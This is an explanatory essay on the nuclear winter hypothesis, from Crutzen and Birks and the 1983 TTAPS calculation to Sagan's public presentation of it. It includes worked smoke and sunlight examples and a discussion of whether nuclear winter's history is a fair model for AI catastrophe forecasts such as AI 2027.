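# The public career of the nuclear winter hypothesis and its use as a model for AI catastrophe scenarios

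## What nuclear winter is and why AI forecasts are compared with it

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the Earth's surface that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The dark smoke would block sunlight for months or years, and harvests could fail even in countries that took no part in the war. In December 1983 the journal *Science* published the calculation that made the idea famous, by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. The paper and the group are both known as TTAPS, from the initials of the five surnames. Some modellers in the mid-1980s instead found a milder and shorter cooling, a "nuclear autumn".

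People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence have recently returned to this history. Some want to publicize those dangers the way nuclear winter was publicized in 1983. Others regard nuclear winter as a false alarm and expect warnings about AI to lose their audience in the same way. Both views depend on what happened to the atmospheric science behind nuclear winter.

### From war to famine

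*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the hypothesis into a sequence of five steps: the war, fire and fuel, smoke, the lofting of the smoke, and its spread around the globe. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, extends the sequence to ecosystems and human societies.

A modeller begins by assuming a war, including the number of warheads, their power, their targets, the height of the explosions and the weather. The National Academies committee proposes four wars as baselines for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Each explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave can blow out some of the flames, but it also breaks buildings open and starts new fires in the wreckage. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind,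 separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising hot air draws in wind from all sides. A firestorm consumes the fuel inside it and can carry smoke very high.

The part of the smoke that matters most is soot, or black carbon, which is dark and absorbs sunlight. Modellers measure it in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million tonnes. In simplified form, the quantity they need is a product:

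soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of burned fuel × share of the soot that rises high enough

If each of the five factors were wrong by a multiple of two, all in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a multiple of 2⁵, or 32. Errors can also cancel, but the National Academies committee warns that uncertainty accumulates along the whole path. It finds the most uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the final effects on ecosystems and economies.

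The soot's height determines how long it stays in the air. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove particles within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above, gets warmer with height, so its air mixes very little vertically. Rain cannot remove smoke there, and particles can stay for years. The updraught of a fierce fire may carry some soot into the stratosphere by itself. Sunlight can lift soot further, because the sunlit soot warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it.

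How dark it gets on the ground depends on the smoke layer's optical depth, τ, a measure of how strongly it blocks light. The share of direct sunlight that passes through is e^(−τ), which is about 37 per cent at an optical depth of 1, about 5 per cent at 3, and less than 1 per cent at 5. Some scattered light also gets through, so the ground is brighter than these figures suggest. Once nearly all the direct light has gone, more smoke makes little difference, so the effects need not grow in proportion to the size of the war.

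Land then cools quickly and the oceans slowly, and changes in the oceans might outlast the smoke by decades. Crops suffer from cold, dim light and lack of rain. Whether people starve depends on food stocks and trade as well as the weather. According to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University, explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, while environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. These indirect deaths are difficult to predict.

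As Scouras and colleagues point out, researchers cannot directly test what the fires of a large nuclear war would do to the atmosphere, so they study the parts separately with theory, computer models and comparable events. Each part is difficult to study for a different reason. The course of the war would depend on the choices of commanders under attack. Researchers cannot burn a modern city to measure its smoke, and the cities that burned in the Second World War differ from modern ones in their materials and layout. Satellites can follow the smoke of a forest fire into the stratosphere, but a full-scale war would produce many plumes at once, from plastics and oil as well as wood, and enough soot to alter the winds that carry it. Famine is hard to study because no modern economy has had to feed itself through several years without a proper summer.

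### The hypothesis since 1982

The early dates in the table come from Scouras and colleagues and from Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) covers the weapons laboratories' return to the subject. The sources for 2026 are a newspaper report, Piacente's *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, and *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament.

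| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Paul Crutzen and John Birks describe how smoke from fires lit by nuclear weapons would affect the atmosphere, without calculating temperatures | Scouras and colleagues |
| 30 October 1983 | Sagan presents nuclear winter to the public in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement | Smithsonian magazine |
| 23 December 1983 | *Science* publishes the TTAPS paper | Smithsonian magazine |
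| 1985 | The US Department of Defense delivers an assessment that Congress had ordered | Scouras and colleagues |
| 1991 | The Cold War ends, and research on nuclear winter has almost stopped | Scouras and colleagues |
| 2007 | New studies of a war between India and Pakistan revive the debate | Scouras and colleagues |
| From 2017 | Scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories resume work on the subject and question the severity of the effects | Ross |
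| 25 June 2025 | The National Academies publish their review | National Academies |
| By April 2026 | A University of Exeter study of a war on the Ukraine–Russia border finds about 1 °C of cooling across the northern hemisphere in the first year, from 5 Tg of soot | Piacente |
| 3 November 2026 | Pugwash publishes papers from a workshop held in Stockholm in June | Pugwash |

A United Nations panel should follow in 2027 with the first UN study of the question since 1988.

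### The AI forecasts

A scenario forecast is a detailed story of one possible future, with dates for its events and a claim about how likely it is. The forecasts discussed here concern superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Many depend on an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which describes, period by period, how a fictional company called OpenBrain might develop superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a "race" ending and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, although they later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

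Like TTAPS in 1983, *AI 2027* came from a small group that started with quantities they could estimate and reasoned, through steps that nobody could test as a whole, to an outcome that would threaten civilisation. Both groups addressed the general public as well as their colleagues. The two works differ in how they can be shown to be right or wrong. TTAPS made a conditional claim that the Earth would cool if a certain kind of war happened, so the absence of nuclear war since 1983 does not refute it. *AI 2027* forecasts events with dates, so people will be able to see where it was wrong once those dates have passed.

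Some comparisons between AI and nuclear winter concern the hazards themselves rather than the warnings about them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI resembles the uncertain, spreading disruption of a nuclear winter more than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. Whether that comparison is right doesn't depend on one's view of Sagan's publicity. The dispute over the publicity comes down to three claims, and a person could consistently accept more than one.

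### Success, overstatement, vindication

Some people claim that the vivid nuclear warnings of 1983 changed minds and policy, and that AI warnings should therefore copy them. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for tighter control of technology, argue this in Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, recorded for the release of a documentary in March 2026. Raskin says they have long thought "we need a Day After for AI". He is referring to *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack that the American network ABC broadcast in the autumn of 1983. Harris and Raskin credit the film with helping to move President Reagan towards the arms treaty of 1987, though Harris concedes that it was not a complete solution. The Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week* similarly says that fear of nuclear winter helped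 lead Washington and Moscow to cut their arsenals.

Documents from the time would support this claim if they showed Reagan, Gorbachev or their advisers changing position after the warnings and giving the warnings as a reason. A shift in opinion polls between the summer of 1983 and the following year would also support it. Evidence that the policies were already under way before that autumn, or that other motives fully explained them in the officials' own papers, would count against it. Memoirs are weaker evidence than memoranda because memoirists know how events turned out. Even if the warnings clearly succeeded in 1983, the same method might not work for AI. Daniel Kwan, a producer of the documentary, says in the same conversation that a film can show the one basic worst case of nuclear war, whereas AI touches so much that "you could make a million movies".

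The overstatement claim is that scientists exaggerated nuclear winter to serve a cause and lost credibility, and that AI forecasters will do the same. Ben Landau-Taylor makes the claim most fully in his essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He attributes the models largely to activist-scientists who openly wanted to frighten world leaders. He adds that smoke from the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that Canadian wildfire smoke in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models implied. He thinks *AI 2027* follows the same pattern, in which intellectuals establish that a catastrophe is possible in principle, then leap to the conclusion that it is near, with elaborate calculations that make the leap look rigorous. He grants that *AI 2027* qualifies its dates, but expects the qualifications to disappear once journalists and activists retell the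 story. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a broader comparison, setting AI extinction beside the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never came.

The parts of this claim need different evidence. If later calculations and real smoke plumes consistently showed weaker effects than TTAPS had published, the original numbers were too high. That would not show exaggeration, because honest scientists also get numbers wrong. Evidence of exaggeration would be signs that the TTAPS scientists knew of milder results and withheld them, or that they made stronger claims to the public than to their colleagues. Lost credibility should be visible in surveys, in press coverage or in the way officials treated the subject. For AI, the claim predicts that events will mostly arrive later or be milder than forecast. Forecast errors in both directions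 would count against it, and so would later climate studies that found effects as severe as the original ones. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe* that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other assertions do.

The vindication claim is that later science upheld the core of the warning, so dismissing it early was the mistake. Ross comes closest to making this claim. He says the large studies of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but confirmed that a superpower war would have catastrophic effects on climate, and that work since 2007 has found severe cooling even with today's smaller arsenals. He adds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found grave effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. In Smithsonian magazine, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik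 Conway make the related argument that supporters of Reagan's missile defence programme attacked Sagan personally because his conclusions threatened it. Ross writes about nuclear weapons, so extending his argument to AI would mean also claiming that critics are now dismissing scenarios such as *AI 2027* for equally poor reasons.

The core claim has to be defined before it is tested, or it can be narrowed afterward to fit the evidence. A fair version is that a war between the superpowers would cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests in countries outside the war. Independent teams would support it by reaching that result with better models, provided they also had good grounds for the amount of soot they assumed. Ross reports that researchers largely agree that there would be substantial cooling if large volumes of smoke reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree on whether the smoke would get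 there. Convincing evidence that city fires would send up little soot, or that rain would remove most of it early, would count against the claim however good the climate models were.

### The evidence available

A general circulation model is a three-dimensional computer model of the atmosphere, often joined to a model of the ocean. It can calculate how much an assumed mass of soot at an assumed height would cool the Earth, but it cannot establish that the soot would reach that height. The Exeter simulation, as Piacente describes it, starts with the 5 Tg of soot already in the stratosphere, so it bears only on the later steps in the chain.

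Observed fires are the closest thing to a test of the earlier links. They show whether smoke rises, how far sunlight lifts it and how soon it disappears. The comparison is always imperfect, because a burning forest or oil field differs from a burning city in fuel and heat, and a single fire is much smaller than the combined fires of a nuclear war.

Archives can show when officials made a decision and what they said to one another in private. Scouras and colleagues, for example, used formerly classified reports that the US government had released under the Freedom of Information Act. But archives cannot show what would have happened if Reagan had never seen the film.

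Some AI forecasts can be scored. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they made concrete predictions partly so that people could judge years later who had been right. Scoring them shows whether events came sooner or later than predicted. However, a good record on the early milestones does not prove that the scenario's ending is right, and one scenario from one team is a small sample.

Repeated surveys can show that people's beliefs have changed, but they rarely show why. An experiment can isolate the effect of presentation by giving a vivid scenario to one randomly chosen group and a dry summary to another, then comparing their answers. It can measure that effect only for as long as the experimenter keeps questioning the groups. It doesn't measure how a scenario affects a president, or a government's decisions over months and years.

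## The 1983 calculation, step by step

### Crutzen and Birks

Before 1982, scientists who asked what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere worried mostly about ozone, the gas in the stratosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. Very large explosions carry nitrogen oxides up to the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and John Birks studied the question for the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio*, which used a war of 5,750 megatons as its reference scenario. (A megaton is the energy of one million tonnes of TNT.) Most of the warheads in that scenario were smaller than a megaton, so most of their nitrogen oxides would stay below the ozone layer. Crutzen and Birks concluded that fires started by the war would matter more. Crutzen and Brauch (2016) reprint the *Ambio* paper in *Paul J. Crutzen*, and a patient reader can redo its smoke calculation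 by hand.

The calculation starts with forests. Crutzen and Birks assumed that one million square kilometres would burn, roughly the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. They thought this was probably too low, and cited a US Forest Service estimate of 0.4 to 6 million square kilometres for an attack on the United States alone. Their million square kilometres held about 22,000 Tg of dry plant matter. Wildfires typically burn a quarter of the plant matter, and each tonne burned gives off about 75 kilograms of particles, which makes about 400 Tg of smoke. When they instead scaled up the known smoke output of American wildfires, they got about 200 Tg, and they kept both numbers as a range.

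If the fires lasted two months and an average particle stayed up for five to ten days, between a twelfth and a sixth of that smoke would be in the air on any given day. Spread over half the northern hemisphere, this smoke would amount to 0.1 to 0.5 grams above each square metre of ground. Crutzen and Birks calculated that the noon sunlight reaching the ground in summer would fall by a factor of 2 to 150.

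That very wide range comes from ordinary disagreements. The quantity of smoke and its lifetime were each uncertain by a factor of two, and the amount of light that a gram of smoke blocks was uncertain by slightly more than two. Together these make a factor of nine in optical depth, and the light that gets through falls exponentially with optical depth, which accounts for the rest of the range. The lower end, at least, had a precedent. In September 1950, smoke from more than a hundred forest fires in western Canada drifted over Washington and halved the sunlight there under a cloudless sky.

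Crutzen and Birks thought the effect of burning cities might be enormous, but they left it out of the calculation because they did not have enough data. They didn't calculate temperatures either, but they expected land temperatures and winds to change. They compared the worst darkness with the aftermath of the asteroid impact that many scientists blamed for the extinctions of 65 million years ago. They also suggested that sunlight might heat the dark smoke and drive some of it into the stratosphere. They called this speculative and proposed testing it with general circulation models.

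### The tools of the TTAPS group

The five TTAPS authors came to the problem from the study of dust. According to a 1985 article in Physics Today, they had all worked on subjects such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars. In each case, fine particles high in the air intercept sunlight before it reaches the ground. In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) recalled that he, Pollack and Toon had calculated how much the Earth should cool after a large eruption. The answer was generally a fraction of a degree, in good agreement with measurements. The three then joined Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for years, and turned to the soil that explosions would throw into the air. When they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke, they added smoke to the study. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter", according to *Atmospheric calculations suggest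 a nuclear winter* in Physics Today.

The model's agreement with the cooling from volcanoes was a limited test of the method. Volcanic haze mostly reflects sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it. A model that correctly predicts half a degree of cooling may also be wrong about thirty degrees, because cooling that large would change the winds and rainfall.

### From the war to the cold

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, linked a war scenario to a model of the particles and then to a model of heat in the atmosphere. They tried many scenarios, with a baseline exchange of 5,000 megatons in more than 10,000 explosions. Scouras and colleagues list the paper among the studies with detailed scenarios, whereas some other researchers leave out the war scenario and begin with an assumed quantity of smoke. The details matter because an explosion at ground level lifts a lot of fine dust,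 while one high above a city spreads its heat over a wider area and can light more fires.

The next step is to estimate the area burned and the fuel on it. The fires in the TTAPS study were in forests, suburbs and cities, which hold very different amounts of fuel. Crutzen and Birks's figures for forests work out at 22 kilograms per square metre. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a later assessment by the international scientific committee SCOPE, includes estimates of 110 kilograms per square metre over 47 to 100 square kilometres of some cities. For the innermost 3 to 13 square kilometres, the estimates approach 470 kilograms per square metre, the density in Hamburg before the firestorm of 1943. That firestorm covered 12 square kilometres, and a modern strategic weapon could set fire to several hundred. The choice between aiming at a city's centre and aiming at its edge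 can therefore change the fuel load about fourfold, even before accounting for how well the fuel burns.

The total smoke is the mass of fuel burned multiplied by the smoke each tonne produces. DeHaas, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, puts the TTAPS baseline at 225 million tonnes (225 Tg). Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, went through the various fuels and arrived at more than 100 Tg of black smoke. The two figures may not count quite the same material, but they show how much competent researchers could differ. There were no good measurements to settle the matter. *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust*, a SCOPE chapter, reports that quantitative data on mass fires were largely lacking, despite all the cities that burned in the Second World War.

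The next step was to estimate how high the smoke would rise. In the TTAPS simulations, thousands of clouds of smoke and dust rose as high as 30 kilometres, but only 5 per cent of the baseline smoke, about 11 Tg, reached the stratosphere. The rest stayed lower, where rain could wash it out, so the length of the cold spell depended heavily on how quickly that happened.

The particle model simulated how the clouds changed over time. Smoke particles collide and stick together, and the bigger clumps fall sooner and can block less light per gram. Rain removes many of the remaining particles. Crutzen and Birks had already pointed out that thick smoke might suppress this rain. A layer of hot, dark air above cooler air stops the cooler air from rising and mixing, and large numbers of smoke particles make cloud droplets too small to fall easily.

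In the last step, the TTAPS group calculated light and temperature with a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air divided into layers. The model calculates how much radiation each layer absorbs and emits, and mixes the air wherever the column becomes unstable. In a clean atmosphere, most sunlight reaches the ground, and the air traps part of the heat the ground gives off. Smoke absorbs the sunlight high up but lets much of the ground's heat escape, so the smoky layer warms while the ground below it freezes.

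*Nuclear winter* reported in its abstract that exchanges of several thousand megatons could reduce average light levels to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Smoke and dust would circle the Earth within one to two weeks, and the freezing would last for months. In 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues summarised their original results in *Climate and Smoke* as an average land cooling of 10 to 25 °C, with a maximum of 30 to 35 °C deep inside the continents.

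The group's more startling finding was that a war of 100 megatons, one fiftieth of the baseline, could cause months of freezing temperatures in the northern summer if the weapons fell on cities. Explosive power is a poor predictor of how much smoke a war produces. A warhead that hits a missile silo in open country raises dust but starts little fire, while one over a city centre ignites the densest fuel. A second warhead on the same city adds less smoke because much of the fuel is already burning. Sunlight also falls exponentially as smoke thickens, so the larger war's extra smoke blocks little additional light.

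This was also the more fragile of the two results, because it depended almost entirely on city fires, which Crutzen and Birks had declined to estimate a year earlier for lack of data. The result mattered a lot politically. In his 1983 policy article, Sagan argued for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could conceivably cause such a catastrophe, so a lower level would require deeper cuts.

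### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much depends on the quantity of smoke. Suppose that 150 Tg of smoke spreads evenly over the northern hemisphere, which has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Each square metre then has 0.59 grams of smoke above it. Crutzen and Birks took from earlier measurements a value of 4 to 9 square metres per gram for the light-blocking power of forest-fire smoke. With the lower value,

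optical depth = 0.59 × 4 ≈ 2.35, and e^(−2.35) ≈ 0.10

so about 10 per cent of the direct light from an overhead Sun gets through. If the fires produce 50 Tg instead, the optical depth is 0.78 and about 46 per cent gets through.

| Smoke | Grams per square metre | Direct light at 4 m² per gram | Direct light at 9 m² per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Tg | 0.20 | 46% | 17% |
| 150 Tg | 0.59 | 10% | 0.5% |
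| 225 Tg | 0.88 | 3% | 0.04% |

Tripling the smoke cubes the share of light that gets through, reducing it from 0.46 to about 0.10 (0.46³). A modeller who estimates 50 Tg of smoke will therefore report a badly dimmed Sun, and one who estimates 150 Tg will report near-darkness, although they agree about all the physics after the fires. A disagreement that large can easily arise, since two estimates of forest smoke in the same paper differed by a factor of two, and city fuel loads vary even more.

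The figures somewhat overstate the darkness, because the range of 4 to 9 counts light that the smoke scatters as well as light that it absorbs, and some scattered light still reaches the ground. Even if 46 per cent of direct sunlight got through, losing the rest for a growing season could ruin crops. With 225 Tg of smoke, the TTAPS baseline, the lower value gives 3 per cent, close to the group's published "few percent". This suggests that their figure for light followed fairly directly from their figure for smoke, and that critics of the result would do best to question the assumptions about the fires first.

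### What one column of air leaves out

The single-column model did not include weather. According to the 1985 article in Physics Today, the group assumed that smoke and dust spread instantly and uniformly over the northern hemisphere. Real smoke would begin as separate plumes with clear sky between them, and patchy smoke always lets through more light on average than the same smoke spread evenly. Suppose that the 150 Tg of the example stayed over half of the hemisphere. Less than 1 per cent of the direct light would get through there, but all of it would reach the other half, so the hemisphere as a whole would receive about 50 per cent instead of 10. People under the smoke would receive less light than if it had spread evenly, at least until the wind moved it.

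Turco and colleagues noted in 1990 that the original calculations had treated land and ocean surfaces separately. The calculations therefore left out the stored ocean heat that wind would carry ashore, especially to coasts, and made the air over land too cold. They also used sunlight averaged over the year. A war in January would block less sunlight than this average implies, over northern lands that were already cold, while a war in July would block more, and would do so during the growing season.

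Other omissions could have made the published results too mild. Without winds, the model could not simulate smoke heated by sunlight rising above the rain, as Crutzen and Birks had suggested it might, or smoke crossing the equator. The TTAPS paper mentioned faster transport to the southern hemisphere as a possibility. In contrast, the missing ocean heat and the evenly spread smoke both made the first weeks look colder than they would probably have been.

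The abstract describes the results as "necessarily imprecise" and claims only that the most probable "first-order" effects, meaning the main effects before any refinement, were serious. That is a fair description of the work, but the abstract does not state how likely any of the cases was, or how many degrees the even layer of smoke had added to the cooling.

### Companion studies

Other groups soon obtained similar temperatures. A 1983 study at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, kept internal for decades, found that a full-scale war would cut the light reaching the northern hemisphere's surface by 90 per cent or more and could cool continental land by up to 30 °C. Portside (2024) carried a summary of the study by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. Livermore had no obvious reason to help a campaign against nuclear weapons, so its agreement lends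 the results some support.

In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published a calculation the same year using a general circulation model that was very coarse by later standards. They also found deep cooling over the continents. In the United States, Covey, Schneider and Thompson reported in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* that continental interiors froze within days in three-dimensional simulations, though modellers later revised the depth and length of the cold. These results supported the last steps of the TTAPS calculation more than the early ones, because the models could all produce similar cooling from the same wrong assumption about the fires.

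*Science* printed a second paper directly after the TTAPS paper, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and nineteen others, again including Sagan. They took the cold and darkness as their starting point, added radiation, and asked what would happen to living things. They thought that a large war could destroy the biological basis of civilisation, at least in the northern hemisphere, and that survivors would face starvation. If the effects also reached the southern hemisphere, they wrote, the extinction of the human species could not be excluded. They gave no probability for extinction, so someone could accept this claim and still think extinction very unlikely.

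The TTAPS paper was more restrained about human survival. *Nuclear Winter* (Turko, Toon and colleagues, 1991), a Russian reprint of the paper, ends its English abstract by saying that the long cold, darkness and radiation could pose a "serious threat" to survivors of the war and to other species. Whoever summarised the paper by Turco and colleagues for NASA's technical database went further and wrote that "many species, including humans, may not survive the war".

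## How the warning reached the public in 1983

The TTAPS group showed its results to other scientists about six months before the public heard of them. From 22 to 26 April 1983, almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Sagan in *Foreign Affairs*. About 40 biologists met the same month to assess how the predicted cold would affect living things, and their conclusions went into the companion paper by Ehrlich and his co-authors.

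Three of the five authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director, Clarence Syvertson, feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine reports that Pollack telephoned Sagan, who talked Syvertson into dropping his objections. Sagan had presented the television series *Cosmos* and was the only one of the five whom the public knew. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, says that Sagan was not a major contributor to the paper's science and that the group needed a famous member to get through the political controversy it expected.

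### Eight weeks in autumn

On Sunday 30 October, more than ten million Americans received *Parade* with their newspapers. The cover showed a globe half in grey shadow and dotted with snow, with the question of whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. The next day, a two-day conference on the biological consequences of nuclear war opened at a Washington hotel. Alan Robock, a climate scientist then at the University of Maryland, described the conference in Science Friday's *40 Years Of Sounding The Alarm On Nuclear Winter* (2023). A satellite link connected the hotel with Moscow, where Aleksandrov and Stenchikov discussed their own calculation. Robock agreed with his interviewer that this made it hard to dismiss the result as one country's propaganda. But by his account, the two teams agreed only on what a given amount of smoke would do.

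The story then made front pages around the world, according to *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* in The Scientist. On 20 November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, and Sagan sat on the panel that discussed it on air immediately afterwards. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, 54 days after the *Parade* article.

Sagan's long policy article appeared in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He cited testimony given to Congress on 10 November and listed the *Science* paper as still in press, so he must have finished the article after the testimony and before the paper was published. In both this article and *Parade*, he gave the paper's title as "Global Atmospheric Consequences of Nuclear War". When *Science* printed the paper, its title began with "Nuclear Winter", a phrase that had already reached millions of people through *Parade*.

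### What *Parade* told its readers

The three publications describe the same calculation for different audiences.

| | *Science* (Turco and colleagues) | *Parade* (Sagan) | *Foreign Affairs* (Sagan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold on land | −15 to −25 °C in many wars of several thousand megatons | −25 °C in the baseline war | A fall of, for example, 40 °C, or 30 °C if winds moderate it |
| Model | A single column of air | Not described | One-dimensional, with the omissions listed |
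| Threshold for catastrophe | "May be" very low | "Is very low" | Very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads |
| Human survival | "Serious threat" to survivors | "Real possibility" of extinction | "Real danger" of extinction |
| Main source of doubt | The range of possible wars and uncertain physical quantities | Something important left out, in either direction | Effects that would lessen the cold and others that would deepen it |

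The most serious discrepancy concerns the model. Sagan told *Parade* readers that the group's work on each case had included calculating how the particles "spread in longitude and latitude", but in *Foreign Affairs* he explained that the calculations "neglect the spreading in latitude and longitude". The second statement is correct. The group had assumed an even layer of smoke, though a reader of *Parade* would have thought the computer had tracked the smoke around the globe.

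The omission affected the temperature too. Sagan reported in *Foreign Affairs* that, on preliminary estimates, atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling in the northern hemisphere by some 30 per cent. He left this correction out of the rest of the article to provide what he called a small margin of safety. In his example the correction is about ten degrees, which would have raised *Parade*'s −25 °C to about −15 °C, still cold enough to destroy any crop. But *Parade* printed the cold end of the published range as the result for the baseline war and left out the range itself. *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives the paper's own figure for that war as −23 °C.

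*Parade* also described the darkness in stronger terms than *Foreign Affairs* did. In *Parade*, the baseline war cuts sunlight to a few per cent of normal, too little "for plants to make a living from photosynthesis". In *Foreign Affairs*, many plants at the same light level would be close to the point where photosynthesis barely keeps pace with their needs.

The wording on extinction also became stronger. Ehrlich and his co-authors, including Sagan, had written only that it could not be excluded. Sagan's phrase "a real possibility" suggests a higher probability, although he never gave a number. Smithsonian magazine later joined the TTAPS paper's sentence about a serious threat to the biologists' sentence about extinction, as if both came from the TTAPS paper.

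Sagan did give *Parade* readers several caveats. He said that the oceans would not freeze, that narrow strips of coast would escape the worst cold, and that a major ice age was unlikely. He also said that the amount of smoke would depend on how the war was fought. He admitted that nobody could test the theory by experiment and that the real effects might be more modest than the group had calculated. But he left out the uncertainty about how much fuel would burn and how much smoke it would give off, which had kept Crutzen and Birks from making an estimate for city fires.

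Sagan also gave readers a reason to discount the caveats he kept, writing that scientists had repeatedly underestimated nuclear weapons. The Bravo test of 1954 had about twice the expected yield, and its fallout reached inhabited islands more than 200 kilometres away. Nobody had foreseen the damage to the ozone layer. He asked whether, with billions of lives at stake, it was more conservative to assume that the results would be better or worse than calculated. This argument is reasonable as advice on how much risk to accept, but it is a poor guide to the temperature after a war, because past surprises about fallout and ozone carry no information about smoke.

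Sagan's article in a Sunday supplement did not mention that the model had no winds. A supplement has little room for modelling assumptions, and most of its readers would not have wanted them, but Sagan had room for one more sentence, since he included the Mariner 9 mission to Mars and the futility of catching a flight to New Zealand. Physics Today's notice for physicists was short but kept the conditional, saying that the phenomenon "might be severe enough" to bring freezing temperatures over large regions.

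### The threshold and the cuts

Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article included a number of warheads and a particular treaty, both of which were missing from *Parade*. He thought the most striking finding was that 100 megatons on cities could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. He inferred that fine particles could build up with only minor effects until they reached a threshold, after which the effects would rapidly become severe. He put that threshold at about 100 Tg of smoke released more or less at once, or "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them.

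Sagan drew several strategic conclusions from this threshold. A convincing first strike on the other side's missiles, bombers and command posts would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. That exceeds the threshold, so the attacker would ruin its own harvests even if the victim never fired back, and Sagan called such an attack national suicide. Missile defence would not help much, because even optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking warheads to get through, and 5 per cent of 18,000 is 900. He saw one technical way out, which was to use small, very accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and start few fires. He disliked it because these warheads would also be ideal for a first strike.

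Sagan wanted to cut nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent. The diplomat George Kennan had proposed halving them as a first step. Sagan compared the proposals then under debate by how soon they would bring arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter. "Build-Down", in which each side would scrap more warheads than it added, would take until about 2020, while "Deep Cuts" could do so by 2000. Once arsenals were well below the threshold, he wrote, no combination of computer failure, miscalculation and madness in high office could cause a nuclear winter.

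Such a guarantee needs a fairly sharp threshold, and the model did not supply one. Locating a threshold requires cases on both sides of it, but Sagan's table has none on the safe side. Its five wars range from 700 to 16,160 explosions, and even the mildest temporarily cools the continents by about 10 °C.

Sunlight also declines gradually as smoke increases, with no sudden drop at 100 Tg. The assumptions that give 46 per cent of direct light for 50 Tg of smoke and 10 per cent for 150 Tg give about 21 per cent for 100 Tg. There may be sharp limits elsewhere, since a crop that survives at 2 °C may die at −2 °C, but they vary with the crop and the month.

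The conversion from smoke to warheads is weaker still. The notes to Sagan's table show that the group did not use the same fire assumptions for its small war as for its large one. In both cases 10 grams of fuel burn on each square centimetre of city centre, which is 100,000 tonnes per square kilometre. In the baseline war 1.1 per cent of that becomes smoke, but in the 100-megaton war 3.3 per cent does. The area that must burn to produce 100 Tg is therefore

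100,000,000 ÷ (100,000 × 0.033) ≈ 30,000 square kilometres

with the small war's assumption, or about 91,000 square kilometres with the baseline's. If each warhead burned 30 square kilometres of city centre, the threshold would be about 1,000 warheads in the first case and 3,000 in the second. A single uncertain percentage moves it from the middle of Sagan's range to well outside it.

*Reason* similarly complained that the group had "unaccountably" doubled the fuel as well as increasing the smoke. Sagan's notes don't support the claim of doubling, at least for the fuel that burns. *Reason* also pointed out that the 5,000-megaton baseline war put only about twice as many explosions over cities as the small one. That makes the similar results less surprising.

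Sagan hedged the threshold more than his critics acknowledged. He said that the range might be somewhat high for explosions over cities, and elsewhere put the threshold for those at a few hundred warheads. In a footnote he widened the range to between several hundred and a few thousand weapons. He wrote that, because of the uncertainty, a prudent policy would assume a value below the low end. His proposed cut of 90 per cent does not quite follow this advice, because it would leave 1,800 warheads, near the top of the range. Getting below 500 would take a cut of more than 97 per cent. He also suggested that about a thousand warheads, the number that explode in his 100-megaton catastrophe, would be ample for deterrence, though he thought considerably fewer would probably be enough.

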